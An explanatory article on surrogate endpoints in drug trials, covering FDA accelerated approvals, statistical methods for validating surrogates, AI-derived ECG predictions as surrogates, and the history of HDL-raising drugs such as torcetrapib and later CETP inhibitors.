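The first argument against the policy is that the FDA has accepted surrogates that were never "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. In 2021 it gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because the drug cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. The rationale was that amyloid causes the disease, but several large trials of other drugs had already shown that clearing it did not reliably slow patients' decline. Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the approval. The drug's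 list price was $56,000 a year, the public insurer Medicare restricted payment for it, and the manufacturer later abandoned it.

Weak evidence of benefit also makes it harder for doctors to decide whether a newly discovered risk is worth taking. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses within a year. Doctors then found that it sometimes led to a rare and serious brain infection. Fleming argued that the decision would have been much easier if trials had already shown that the drug kept patients out of wheelchairs.

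Promised follow-up trials can be hard to carry out. McIntyre points out that once a drug is on sale, many patients would rather take it than join a study in which they might receive something else. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs, counting each use of a drug separately, that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017 and so had at least five years of follow-up. For 20 of the 46 (43 percent), a confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still awaiting a decision.

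At least nine uses therefore won regular approval without evidence that patients lived longer or better. One reason is that the confirmatory trial may itself use a surrogate. Among all the conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, including more recent ones, slightly more relied on progression-free survival than on overall survival. The 43 percent may understate how often the surrogates were right, since some of the other drugs may help patients in ways their trials were too small or too short to show. But after more than five years, no trial had shown that the drug helped patients live longer or better for over half of these uses.

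Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the surrogate saves and what other treatments patients have. McIntyre doubts the value of an unvalidated surrogate that gives an answer only a year or two sooner, in a disease that progresses slowly and has other treatments. The HIV drugs were the opposite case. Companies also use surrogates outside such emergencies. McIntyre cites reviews in which the share of new American drugs approved on a surrogate rose from 48 percent in 1995–1997 to 60 percent in 2015–2017, and reached 94 percent for cancer drugs in 2020.

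The Institute for Progress mainly objects to where regulators apply their scrutiny. Older surrogates stay on the FDA's list because of precedent, while researchers who propose a new one through the agency's formal qualification programme face years of work. The FDA qualified bone density, which had misled doctors about fluoride, as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials on 19 December 2025. The effort had started in 2013 and needed no new trials, because decades of osteoporosis research had already recorded both bone density and fractures. Researchers had to show that treatments' effects on density predicted their effects on fractures across many existing trials.

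## Judging surrogates across many trials, 1992 to today

Statisticians first tried to judge surrogates from one trial at a time, but they learned very little from a single trial. During the 1990s they worked out how to compare treatments' effects across trials, as the bone-density researchers later did.

### Freedman's proportion explained

Because their 1992 test of the capture condition can't confirm a good surrogate, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin also suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

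proportion explained = 1 − (treatment's effect on the true outcome, adjusted for the surrogate) ÷ (its effect without the adjustment)

The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole effect, and 0 if adjusting changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues would accept a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval was above a level such as 0.5 or 0.75.

Buyse and Molenberghs tried this on the trial of interferon-alpha for macular degeneration. The odds of losing three lines of vision within a year were 1.93 times as high on the drug as on placebo, and 1.44 times as high after adjustment for vision at six months. On the log scale usually used for odds ratios, the proportion explained was 1 − 0.36/0.66, or 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35, so the surrogate might have explained none of the effect or all of it. Even with ten times as many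 patients and the same percentages, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

The estimate is unstable because its denominator is the treatment's effect on the true outcome. In most trials that effect is small compared with its uncertainty, so the denominator may be close to zero and the estimate can take almost any value.

More data would not turn the measure into a true proportion. In the earlier worked example, the drug that suppressed extra heartbeats raised the death rate by 2.2 percentage points overall, and by 5 points among patients with the same recording. The proportion explained is 1 − 5/2.2, or about −1.3. If the bypass pathway had added only 1 point of risk, the drug would have lowered the death rate by 1.8 points overall, and the proportion would be about 1.6. If the pathway had added 2.8 points, the overall effect would be zero and the proportion would be undefined. The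 proportion can fall between 0 and 1 only if the surrogate and the bypass pathway push the death rate in the same direction.

### Relative effect and adjusted association

In 1998 Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing the proportion with two measures. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association is the strength of the link between the surrogate and the true outcome among patients on the same treatment. It is an odds ratio for yes-or-no data and a correlation for continuous data. Researchers can calculate both measures from a single trial if it recorded the surrogate and the true outcome for each patient.

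In the eye trial, the relative effect was 0.94, with an interval from 0.20 to 3.15, so the drug's effect on vision at one year might have been anywhere from a fifth of its effect at six months to about three times as large. The adjusted association was much clearer. Patients who had lost two lines by six months had about 18.5 times the odds of a three-line loss at one year as others on the same treatment, with an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. The trial's 190 patients were enough to show that early loss of vision predicted later loss, but too few to show how well the drug's early effect predicted its later one.

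Molenberghs and colleagues showed that, for continuous measures, Freedman's proportion mixes these two quantities with a third:

proportion explained = adjusted association × (spread of the true outcome ÷ spread of the surrogate) ÷ relative effect

The spreads are standard deviations among patients on the same treatment, and their ratio does not measure the quality of the surrogate. If a different instrument halved the surrogate's spread and left the other two quantities unchanged, the proportion explained would double.

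Using the relative effect to predict another treatment's benefit also requires two assumptions that researchers can't check with a single trial, because one trial provides only one pair of effects. In two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, for example, the effect on survival was 0.65 times the effect on time to progression. Applying that figure to another treatment assumes that the ratio stays the same. It also assumes that a treatment with no effect on progression has no effect on survival, which means assuming there is no bypass pathway.

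### Individual-level and trial-level R-squared

In *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000), Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues judged surrogates across many trials. Each trial provides the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome, and researchers can plot each pair as a point. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the true outcome.

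The trial-level R-squared measures how closely the points follow the line. It is the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate can predict. In its simpler form, it is

trial-level R² = (covariance of the two effects)² ÷ (variance of the effect on the surrogate × variance of the effect on the true outcome)

where the covariance measures how far the two effects rise and fall together across trials. A fuller version also uses each trial's average surrogate value in the comparison group. The individual-level R-squared is the square of the adjusted association, calculated among patients in the same trial and on the same treatment. Both range from 0 to 1.

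The line does not have to pass through zero. Suppose each drug in a family adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death through a bypass pathway, but saves 4 lives for every 100 patients whose extra beats it removes. A drug that removes the beats in an additional 70 percent of patients raises the death rate by 2.2 points, and one that removes them in an additional 35 percent raises it by 3.6. The trial-level R-squared is 1, even though the surrogate fails the capture condition. A researcher with data on the whole family would correctly predict that a new drug in the family would increase deaths.

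Molenberghs and colleagues applied the old and new measures to five datasets. For the eye disease, they used the number of letters each patient could read, so their proportion explained differs from the 0.45 above.

| Data | Surrogate and true outcome | Proportion explained (95% interval) | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at six months; vision at one year | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) | 0.48 | 0.69 |
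| Advanced ovarian cancer | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Advanced colorectal cancer | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Schizophrenia, five trials | Symptom scale; doctor's overall rating | 0.81 (0.46 to 1.67) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Schizophrenia, one trial | Symptom scale; doctor's overall rating | −0.94 (unlimited) | 0.55 | 0.70 |

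The new measures produced usable results where the proportion explained did not. Vision at six months had passed the test of the capture condition, but judging by these figures, it seems a poor substitute for vision at one year. Alonso and colleagues reanalysed the yes-or-no version and found a trial-level R-squared of only 0.38.

However, none of these datasets contained enough trials for the method, so the researchers treated each hospital or doctor as a small trial. The ovarian cancer data came from four trials, which they divided into 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. If the patients who receive the drug in a small unit happen to have slow-growing tumours, the drug will seem to delay both progression and death there, which can make the two effects look more closely related than they are. All 50 units also compared the same two drug combinations, so the figure of 0.94 is weak evidence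 about any other treatment.

Predictions for a new trial can be imprecise even when R-squared is high. In a Danish ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, the more intensive combination lengthened the typical time to progression by about 28 percent. Buyse and colleagues used data from the hospitals in the two largest trials to predict a 19 percent gain in survival, close to the observed 15 percent. But the uncertainty around the prediction ranged from a loss of about 8 percent to a gain of about 53 percent. Using the surrogate would also have saved little time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

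The method needs records for individual patients from many randomized trials that measured both endpoints, and the effects have to vary from trial to trial. Buyse and colleagues could fit the full statistical model every time with 50 simulated trials whose effects varied widely, but with ten trials that varied little, their software found a solution in only 44 percent of attempts.

### Which level matters

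A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting a treatment's effect across trials. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of earlier trials in which chemotherapy shrank tumours in significantly more patients, and patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. Yet the effects on shrinkage hardly predicted the effects on survival. A regulator therefore could not use shrinkage to determine whether a new drug would prolong life, although it could help a doctor judge a patient's prognosis.

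Statisticians disagree about whether a surrogate needs a strong link to the outcome both in individual patients and across trials. In 2000 Buyse and colleagues required both, and thought that a surrogate with a weak link in individual patients was unlikely to be good even if its trial-level R-squared was 1. Alonso and colleagues argue that someone who only wants to predict a treatment's effect in a new trial can ignore the individual level. They seem to be right about this if there are enough trials to estimate the trial-level link well. When there are few trials, a weak link in individual patients is a reason to suspect that a strong link across trials is partly luck.

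### The surrogate threshold effect

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure of how much a drug must improve the surrogate before patients can expect a benefit. A doctor cannot work this out from an R-squared of 0.7 alone. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some effect on the true outcome. To find it, researchers draw a line through the trials' results and add a band that should contain 95 percent of future trials. The threshold is the point at which the whole band lies on the side of benefit. Calculating the threshold requires the same data as the trial-level R-squared.

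Buyse and colleagues calculated this threshold for colorectal cancer from ten trials with 10,255 patients whose tumors could be removed by surgery. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a treatment had to reduce the rate of recurrence or death by at least 7 percent. Because a new trial's hazard ratio is an estimate, the upper end of its confidence interval should also be below 0.93. A hazard ratio of 0.85 would qualify with an interval from 0.78 to 0.92, but not with one from 0.75 to 0.96.

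The result for advanced disease was less robust. Across ten trials with 3,089 patients, effects on progression-free survival had a correlation of 0.99 with effects on overall survival, and the threshold was 0.86. Without one 150-patient trial that had found extreme benefits on both measures, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold to 0.77. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with that trial and kept it, but they also fitted a line using a method that gives outlying trials less influence. For a drug that reduced the rate of progression or death by 20 percent, the ordinary line predicts a death rate about 14 percent lower, and the alternative line predicts one about 6 percent lower.

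Later research supports the more cautious reading. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviewed meta-analyses of colorectal cancer published up to June 2024. The median trial-level R-squared was 0.92 for disease-free survival, 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumour shrinkage. The figure for progression-free survival roughly matches the 2008 data without the extreme trial, since 0.74 squared is 0.55. It is also hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress' description of that endpoint as a very good predictor in advanced colorectal cancer.

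A threshold assumes that the next drug will behave like the earlier ones. The drugs in the colorectal data were mostly conventional chemotherapy, and Buyse and colleagues warned that newer antibodies such as bevacizumab, which work differently, might not show the same relationship. In their 2000 paper, they called this assumption a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. Data from many trials therefore reduce the need to argue from mechanism, but someone still has to argue that the new drug acts enough like the old ones.

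### Principal surrogacy

Frangakis and Rubin took a different approach in 2002, based on what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Every patient has two possible surrogate values, one on the drug and one on placebo. Suppose we could sort patients by this pair. *Hard, harder, hardest* explains that, for a good surrogate, the drug should have little or no effect on the true outcome in patients whose surrogate it does not change, and some effect in those whose surrogate it does change. *Informed decision‐making* calls the first requirement causal necessity. A measure that meets such requirements is a principal surrogate.

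This avoids a weakness of the capture condition, which compares treated and untreated patients with the same observed surrogate value, who may differ in other ways. Each patient's pair of possible values is fixed, like age, so among patients with the same pair, the drug was assigned at random.

A trial reveals only one value of each pair, so researchers have to estimate the other from measurements made before treatment and from assumptions they often cannot test. This is easier in vaccine trials, because people who have never been exposed to a virus will usually have almost no antibodies to it on placebo. In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens extended the idea to a graph of how the effect on the true outcome varies with the effect on the surrogate.

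### The surrogate paradox

Principal surrogacy does not guarantee that a drug that improves the surrogate will help patients. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed that a treatment can worsen the true outcome even when it improves a surrogate that itself improves that outcome on average. They called this the surrogate paradox and found that it can occur with surrogates that meet several of the published definitions, including Frangakis and Rubin's. Many statisticians also use the term when the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, whether or not it causes them.

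In 2013, VanderWeele identified three sources of the surrogate paradox, and MacCormick and colleagues restate them as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate. One source is a direct effect, in which the treatment harms patients through a pathway that bypasses the surrogate, as encainide and flecainide probably did.

Another is confounding, in which some third factor makes the surrogate look protective. Suppose half of patients are robust and have a certain protein in their blood, while the other half are frail and lack it. The protein raises the risk of death from 2 to 3 percent in robust patients and would raise it from 10 to 11 percent in frail ones. Patients with the protein die less often because they are robust, but a drug that gives it to everyone raises the overall death rate from 6.5 to 7 percent.

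The remaining source is that the patients whose surrogate improves may not be the ones who would benefit from the improvement. In the following invented example, the surrogate is either on or off.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Surrogate on placebo | Surrogate on the drug | Risk of death on placebo | Risk of death on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug switches the surrogate on | 60% | Off | On | 4% | 6% |
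| Drug changes nothing, surrogate on | 20% | On | On | 2% | 2% |
| Drug changes nothing, surrogate off | 20% | Off | Off | 10% | 10% |

In the placebo group, patients with the surrogate on have a 2 percent risk of death. Those with it off average 5.5 percent, because they include three patients at 4 percent for every one at 10 percent. A doctor would reasonably expect the surrogate to be protective.

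A surrogate can lower the risk of death on average even when a drug that switches it on raises the death rate. Suppose the drug cannot change the surrogate in 40 percent of patients, and that having it on would lower their risk of death from 10 to 2 percent. In the other 60 percent, the drug switches the surrogate on, which raises their risk from 4 to 6 percent. If researchers could switch the surrogate on in every patient, 4.4 percent would die, compared with 6.4 percent if they could switch it off in every patient. But the drug switches it on only in the second group, so the share of patients with the surrogate on rises from 20 to 80 percent, and the death rate rises from 4.8 to 6.0 percent.

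The drug affects survival only by switching on the surrogate, so a bypass pathway cannot explain the result. Confounding does not explain it either, because the surrogate's true average effect is protective. The surrogate even meets the requirements for a principal surrogate, since the drug affects deaths only where it changes the surrogate, but there it increases them.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

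*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox:

1. Within each treatment group, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes.
2. For every level of the surrogate, at least as large a share of patients exceeds it on the treatment as on placebo.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment do at least as well as those on placebo.

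These conditions are enough because we can get from the placebo group's average risk to the treated group's in two steps. First, we give the placebo group the treated group's surrogate values but keep the placebo risk at each value. The first two conditions ensure that this doesn't raise the average risk. We then replace the placebo risks with the treated group's risks, and the third condition ensures that the average doesn't rise at this step either. The treatment therefore does no overall harm.

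The second condition requires more than an improvement in the surrogate's average level. Suppose the risk of death is 1 percent at a good level of the surrogate, 2 percent at a middle level and 10 percent at a bad level. A drug moves 200 patients from the middle level to the good one and 100 from the middle to the bad one. The average level improves, but the drug prevents two deaths and causes eight. The condition excludes this drug because it requires at least as many patients above every level with treatment as without it.

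The hypothetical drug that switches on the surrogate in the wrong people meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Among patients with the surrogate on, 5 percent die on the drug and 2 percent on placebo. Among those with it off, 10 percent die on the drug and 5.5 percent on placebo.

Failing a condition does not prove that a drug is harmful, since its benefit through the surrogate can outweigh a small harm that bypasses the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes other conditions that researchers can test because they involve only observed data. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Yin and colleagues (2020) found testable conditions that are sufficient and almost necessary.

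Researchers can check all three listed conditions in a randomized trial that records both the surrogate and the true outcome. For a new drug with no data on deaths, they can check the second condition, but the first only among patients on placebo. They can't check the third, so they have to assume that it carries over from earlier drugs. Hsiao and colleagues (2025) studied how well conclusions hold when a new study departs from such assumptions by a controlled amount. Without that assumption, researchers are left with VanderWeele's three questions, which MacCormick and colleagues acknowledge call for subjective judgement.

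### Predictions by AI as surrogates

In 2026 several medical papers discussed using an AI model's prediction as the surrogate. Such models can now detect signs of structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that is cheap and takes minutes. If a drug lowered the predicted risk, researchers might not have to wait years to see whether patients develop heart failure.

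*Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this would be valid. Researchers train a model on untreated patients' ECGs and later outcomes, then apply it to each treated patient's ECGs from before and after treatment. If the two recordings are two years apart, the model predicts the risk seven years after the first and five years after the second, so both predictions refer to the same date. The difference between them is the estimated treatment effect.

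Even a model that predicts perfectly in untreated patients can get this wrong. In the on-or-off surrogate example, a model trained on the placebo group would estimate the risk of death as 2 percent with the surrogate on and 5.5 percent with it off. After treatment, 80 percent of patients have it on, so the model would predict a death rate of 2.7 percent. The actual rate is 6.0 percent. Training on more untreated patients would make the model's estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong.

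Among other things, Dean and colleagues require the ECG after treatment to meet what is in effect Prentice's capture condition. They describe this as much stronger than a close association between the ECG and heart failure. Every way the drug affects heart failure must show up as a change in the ECG, and the model must have learned what those changes mean from patients who never took the drug.

Researchers can test some of the other assumptions by checking whether treated patients' ECGs resemble those in the training data and whether adding an earlier ECG improves the prediction. They can't test the capture condition without outcomes from treated patients, so they have to justify it using what they know about how the drug works. That may be harder than with a conventional surrogate, because it isn't always clear which features of the ECG a model uses.

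The condition is easier to defend when the model only automates a measurement that doctors already make. The FDA has approved AIM-MASH, an AI tool that assesses biopsies in a fatty liver disease, for use in trials. If the tool reads biopsies accurately, it can replace a pathologist's reading, but that accuracy doesn't establish whether a better biopsy result means less liver failure.

When researchers cannot justify the assumptions, Dean and colleagues suggest observing the true outcome in a small number of patients and using the model's errors to correct the estimate for the rest. This can correct errors introduced by the treatment only if some of those patients have taken the drug and researchers follow them for as long as the outcome takes to appear.

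## Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol, from the 1970s to today

People call HDL cholesterol "good cholesterol" because those with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Drug companies spent decades looking for ways to raise it, and by the 2000s they had drugs that could double it. The first of these to reach a large trial increased deaths, and most of the later ones did not prevent heart attacks.

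Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels inside lipoproteins, tiny particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries much of it and can leave it in artery walls, where it builds up into plaques. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) can pick up cholesterol from tissues. An HDL cholesterol test measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles in a blood sample contain, usually in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

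### The HDL hypothesis

In 1975 Miller and Miller proposed in *The Lancet* that low HDL speeds up artery disease because the body clears less cholesterol from artery walls. Two years later the Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town, reported on 1,025 men and 1,445 women who began without heart disease, 142 of whom developed it over about four years. HDL cholesterol predicted heart disease better than any other blood fat in this mostly older group. In 1989 researchers combined four American studies and found that each additional mg/dL of HDL cholesterol was associated with a 2 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease in men and a 3 percent lower risk in women.

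The biological explanation, reverse cholesterol transport, was older than the Framingham result. In an artery wall, scavenging white blood cells fill with cholesterol. HDL's main protein, apolipoprotein A-I, draws some of it out of these cells. The HDL particle then carries it through the blood to the liver, which excretes it in bile. If more HDL meant that more cholesterol was removed this way, raising HDL should shrink plaques or at least slow their growth.

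The case for HDL had the same two parts as the case for suppressing extra heartbeats, and a similar weakness. People with low HDL are more likely to smoke, to be overweight and inactive, and to have diabetes or high triglycerides (another blood fat). In 2009 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration adjusted for many such factors in records of about 300,000 people, and an HDL level 15 mg/dL higher was still associated with a 22 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease. This didn't show that HDL itself lowered the risk, since smokers' stained fingers also still predicted readmission to hospital after adjustment.

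A second difficulty was that the hypothesis concerned the flow of cholesterol from the arteries to the liver, while a blood test measures the amount in HDL at one moment. That amount rises if HDL collects more cholesterol, but also if HDL unloads it more slowly.

Early drug trials gave mixed support for raising HDL. In 1999 the American trial VA-HIT reported results for gemfibrozil in 2,531 men with heart disease and low HDL. The drug raised HDL by 6 percent, left LDL unchanged and reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 22 percent. It also lowered triglycerides by 31 percent, so the rise in HDL was not the only possible explanation for the benefit. A year later, in a trial of 3,090 patients, the related drug bezafibrate raised HDL three times as much but did not significantly reduce heart attacks or sudden deaths.

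### What CETP does

*Unravelling HDL* describes how cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) moves cholesteryl ester, the form in which lipoproteins store cholesterol, from HDL to LDL and similar particles in exchange for triglycerides. Drugs that block CETP keep this cholesterol in HDL, which raises HDL cholesterol. The stronger drugs also lower LDL cholesterol.

Inherited variants made CETP look like a good drug target. The review *Obicetrapib*, named after a recent CETP inhibitor, traces the idea to a 1990 discovery that people with a genetic lack of CETP had very high HDL and apparently less coronary disease. Larger studies later linked common variants that weaken CETP to fewer heart attacks, and blocking CETP protected rabbits from artery disease. Developers at first regarded the fall in LDL as an extra benefit on top of the rise in HDL. But the variants change both HDL and LDL, so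 the genetic studies could not show which change protected people.

Some early evidence was unfavourable. In 1996 a study of Japanese-American men in Honolulu found more coronary disease in those with CETP mutations, despite their higher HDL, though a later follow-up did not confirm it. The biochemistry was also ambiguous, and a CETP inhibitor could plausibly help or harm. It raises HDL, but in humans much of the cholesterol that HDL collects reaches the liver by way of CETP and LDL, so the drug also blocks one of the routes by which cholesterol was thought to be cleared from the arteries.

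### Torcetrapib before the large trial

Pfizer's torcetrapib was the first CETP inhibitor tested in large trials. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes an early study in healthy volunteers, in which the highest dose blocked more than 80 percent of CETP activity. HDL cholesterol rose by up to 90 percent, far more than with any earlier drug, and LDL cholesterol fell by up to 42 percent.

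Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and Pfizer knew this before the large trial ended. In the earlier trials, the dose the company chose raised it by an average of about 2 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), which seemed acceptable given how much the drug changed cholesterol.

Three trials used imaging to see whether torcetrapib slowed artery disease. All the patients took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. RADIANCE 1 enrolled 900 people with an inherited form of high cholesterol and used ultrasound to measure the wall thickness of their carotid arteries, in the neck, over two years. With torcetrapib, HDL rose by 52 percent, LDL fell by 21 percent, and systolic blood pressure rose by 2.8 mm Hg. The artery walls did not thicken more slowly, and in one segment, the common carotid, they thickened more. RADIANCE 2, with 752 patients who had a more common mixture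 of abnormal blood fats, also found no benefit.

The third trial, ILLUSTRATE, measured plaque with an ultrasound probe inside the coronary arteries. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports no overall benefit among 910 patients, although plaques shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL rose most. Those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways, as did the heart attack survivors whose extra beats were easy to suppress.

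An image of an artery is also a surrogate for a heart attack. In this case it was a better surrogate than HDL, because it correctly cast doubt on the expected benefit. The results of the three imaging trials came out in 2007, too late to help, because the trial that counted heart attacks and deaths had already ended.

### ILLUMINATE

That trial, called ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* describes a run-in period of 4 to 10 weeks, during which doctors raised each patient's dose of atorvastatin as needed to bring LDL below 100 mg/dL. Investigators then added torcetrapib or a placebo, so the trial compared a statin plus torcetrapib with a statin alone in patients who were already well treated.

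On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib was one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later, the company stopped its trial of the drug on the advice of the safety monitoring committee, because more patients were dying with torcetrapib than without it. The median follow-up was 550 days.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that torcetrapib changed blood fats as its designers intended. After a year, HDL cholesterol was 72.1 percent above its starting level and LDL cholesterol was 24.9 percent below.

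| | Torcetrapib and atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,533 | 7,534 | |
| Major cardiovascular events | 464 (6.2%) | 373 (5.0%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 (1.2%) | 59 (0.8%) | 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19) |

Major cardiovascular events were coronary deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions for unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. There was about one extra death for every 220 patients who took torcetrapib, compared with one for every 22 who took encainide or flecainide in CAST. A doctor with a hundred patients on torcetrapib would probably not have noticed anything unusual. Detecting an excess this small took a trial ten times the size of CAST's comparison of those two drugs.

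### Two explanations for the deaths

Barter and colleagues left open whether torcetrapib did harm by acting on something other than CETP (an off-target effect) or whether blocking CETP is itself harmful.

The trial's measurements pointed to an off-target effect. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, about twice as much as in the earlier studies. Blood levels of aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys keep sodium and lose potassium, also rose. Consistent with this, the patients' sodium went up and their potassium went down. Among patients on torcetrapib, the risk of death was higher in those whose potassium fell more than the median, or whose bicarbonate, another salt that aldosterone affects, rose more than the median. Barter and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and patients who were already sicker may have reacted more strongly to the drug.

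Experiments in rats provided cleaner evidence, because rats have no CETP. Torcetrapib still raised their blood pressure, according to *High-Density Lipoprotein*, so blocking CETP could not have caused that rise.

The evidence that blocking CETP was harmful was weaker. Blocking it could have trapped cholesterol in HDL particles that then worked badly, or stopped cholesterol from reaching the liver through LDL. Nine patients on torcetrapib died of infections, compared with none on atorvastatin alone, and HDL is known to bind some bacterial toxins. But nine deaths are too few to be strong evidence, and nobody had predicted them.

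The rise in blood pressure probably does not fully explain the result. Trials of blood-pressure drugs suggest that a rise of 5.4 mm Hg would increase cardiovascular events by about an eighth, and the fall in LDL should have roughly cancelled that increase, yet events rose by a quarter. If the off-target explanation is right, the excess aldosterone must also have done harm in other ways, for example by directly damaging the heart and blood vessels.

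*High-Density Lipoprotein* objects that no off-target effect could plausibly be large enough to explain the whole result. Such an effect would have to cause the observed harm and also cancel the benefit that the hypothesis predicted. The review counts a 25 percent increase in deaths, plus expected reductions of 25 percent from lower LDL and 75 percent from higher HDL that did not occur.

These figures are rough, because the 25 percent was the increase in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and the percentages can't simply be added together. But a more careful calculation supports the same argument. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose from 49 to 83 mg/dL. At 2 percent per mg/dL, the rate from the 1989 analysis, that should have halved the number of coronary events. For events to rise by a quarter instead, the side effect would have had to multiply the risk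 by 2.5. It is easier to believe that the drug was moderately toxic and that raising HDL had no benefit, as with haematocrit in kidney failure.

By 2007, the ILLUMINATE trial had shown that torcetrapib harmed people, but not that raising HDL was useless. Raising HDL was only one of the drug's three or more effects, so supporters of the HDL hypothesis could reasonably ask for a trial of a drug with fewer other effects.

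### The later trials

Investigators ran six more large trials, with four other CETP inhibitors or HDL treatments besides niacin, an old vitamin-based drug.

The table lists them alongside ILLUMINATE. The last column gives the hazard ratio or relative risk for each trial's main outcome, which combines heart attacks, cardiovascular deaths and usually some related events.

| Treatment (trial, year published) | Patients | Change in HDL cholesterol | Main outcome, treatment against comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
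|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE, 2007) | 15,067 | +72% | 6.2% against 5.0% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Niacin (AIM-HIGH, 2011) | 3,414 | +25% (comparison group +10%) | 16.4% against 16.2% | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.21) |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES, 2012) | 15,871 | +31 to 40% (placebo +4 to 11%) | 8.3% against 8.0% | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Niacin with laropiprant (HPS2-THRIVE, 2014) | 25,673 | about +14% | 13.2% against 13.7% | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
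| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE, 2017) | 12,092 | +133% | 12.9% against 12.8% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL, 2017) | 30,449 | +104% | 10.8% against 11.8% | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |
| Infused HDL protein, CSL112 (AEGIS-II, 2024) | 18,219 | HDL's main protein about doubled for a short time | 4.8% against 5.2% | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.05) |

Roche's dalcetrapib, a weaker CETP inhibitor, provided the cleanest test of whether raising HDL prevents coronary events. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* notes that it raised HDL without changing LDL. It also barely affected blood pressure. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by about 11 or 12 mg/dL more than placebo did. If each mg/dL lowered coronary risk by 2 percent, that increase should have prevented about a fifth of coronary events. The trial's confidence interval rules out a reduction larger than 7 percent. Roche stopped developing the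 drug in 2012.

Researchers then looked for patients whom dalcetrapib might still help. A genetic analysis of the trial suggested that the drug prevented cardiovascular events in people with one version of the ADCY9 gene and harmed people with another. A new trial enrolled 6,147 patients with the favourable version. In 2022 it reported a hazard ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03), so the benefit remained unproved.

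A trial of Eli Lilly's evacetrapib tested whether dalcetrapib had failed because it was too weak. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol and lowered LDL cholesterol by 31 percent, but patients taking it had cardiovascular events at almost the same rate as patients on placebo. Slightly fewer patients died on evacetrapib than on placebo. Evacetrapib blocked CETP at least as thoroughly as torcetrapib, so blocking CETP is unlikely to have caused the extra deaths in ILLUMINATE.

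The result also puzzled people who trusted LDL cholesterol as an indicator, because a fall of that size should have helped. One reason may be that the trial stopped after a median of 26 months, and the benefit of lower LDL grows with time. Another is that the fall in LDL cholesterol exaggerated the change in the number of particles. Apolipoprotein B, a protein that indicates how many LDL and similar particles are in the blood, fell by only about 15 percent, so the drug had apparently left many of the particles in place with less cholesterol in each.

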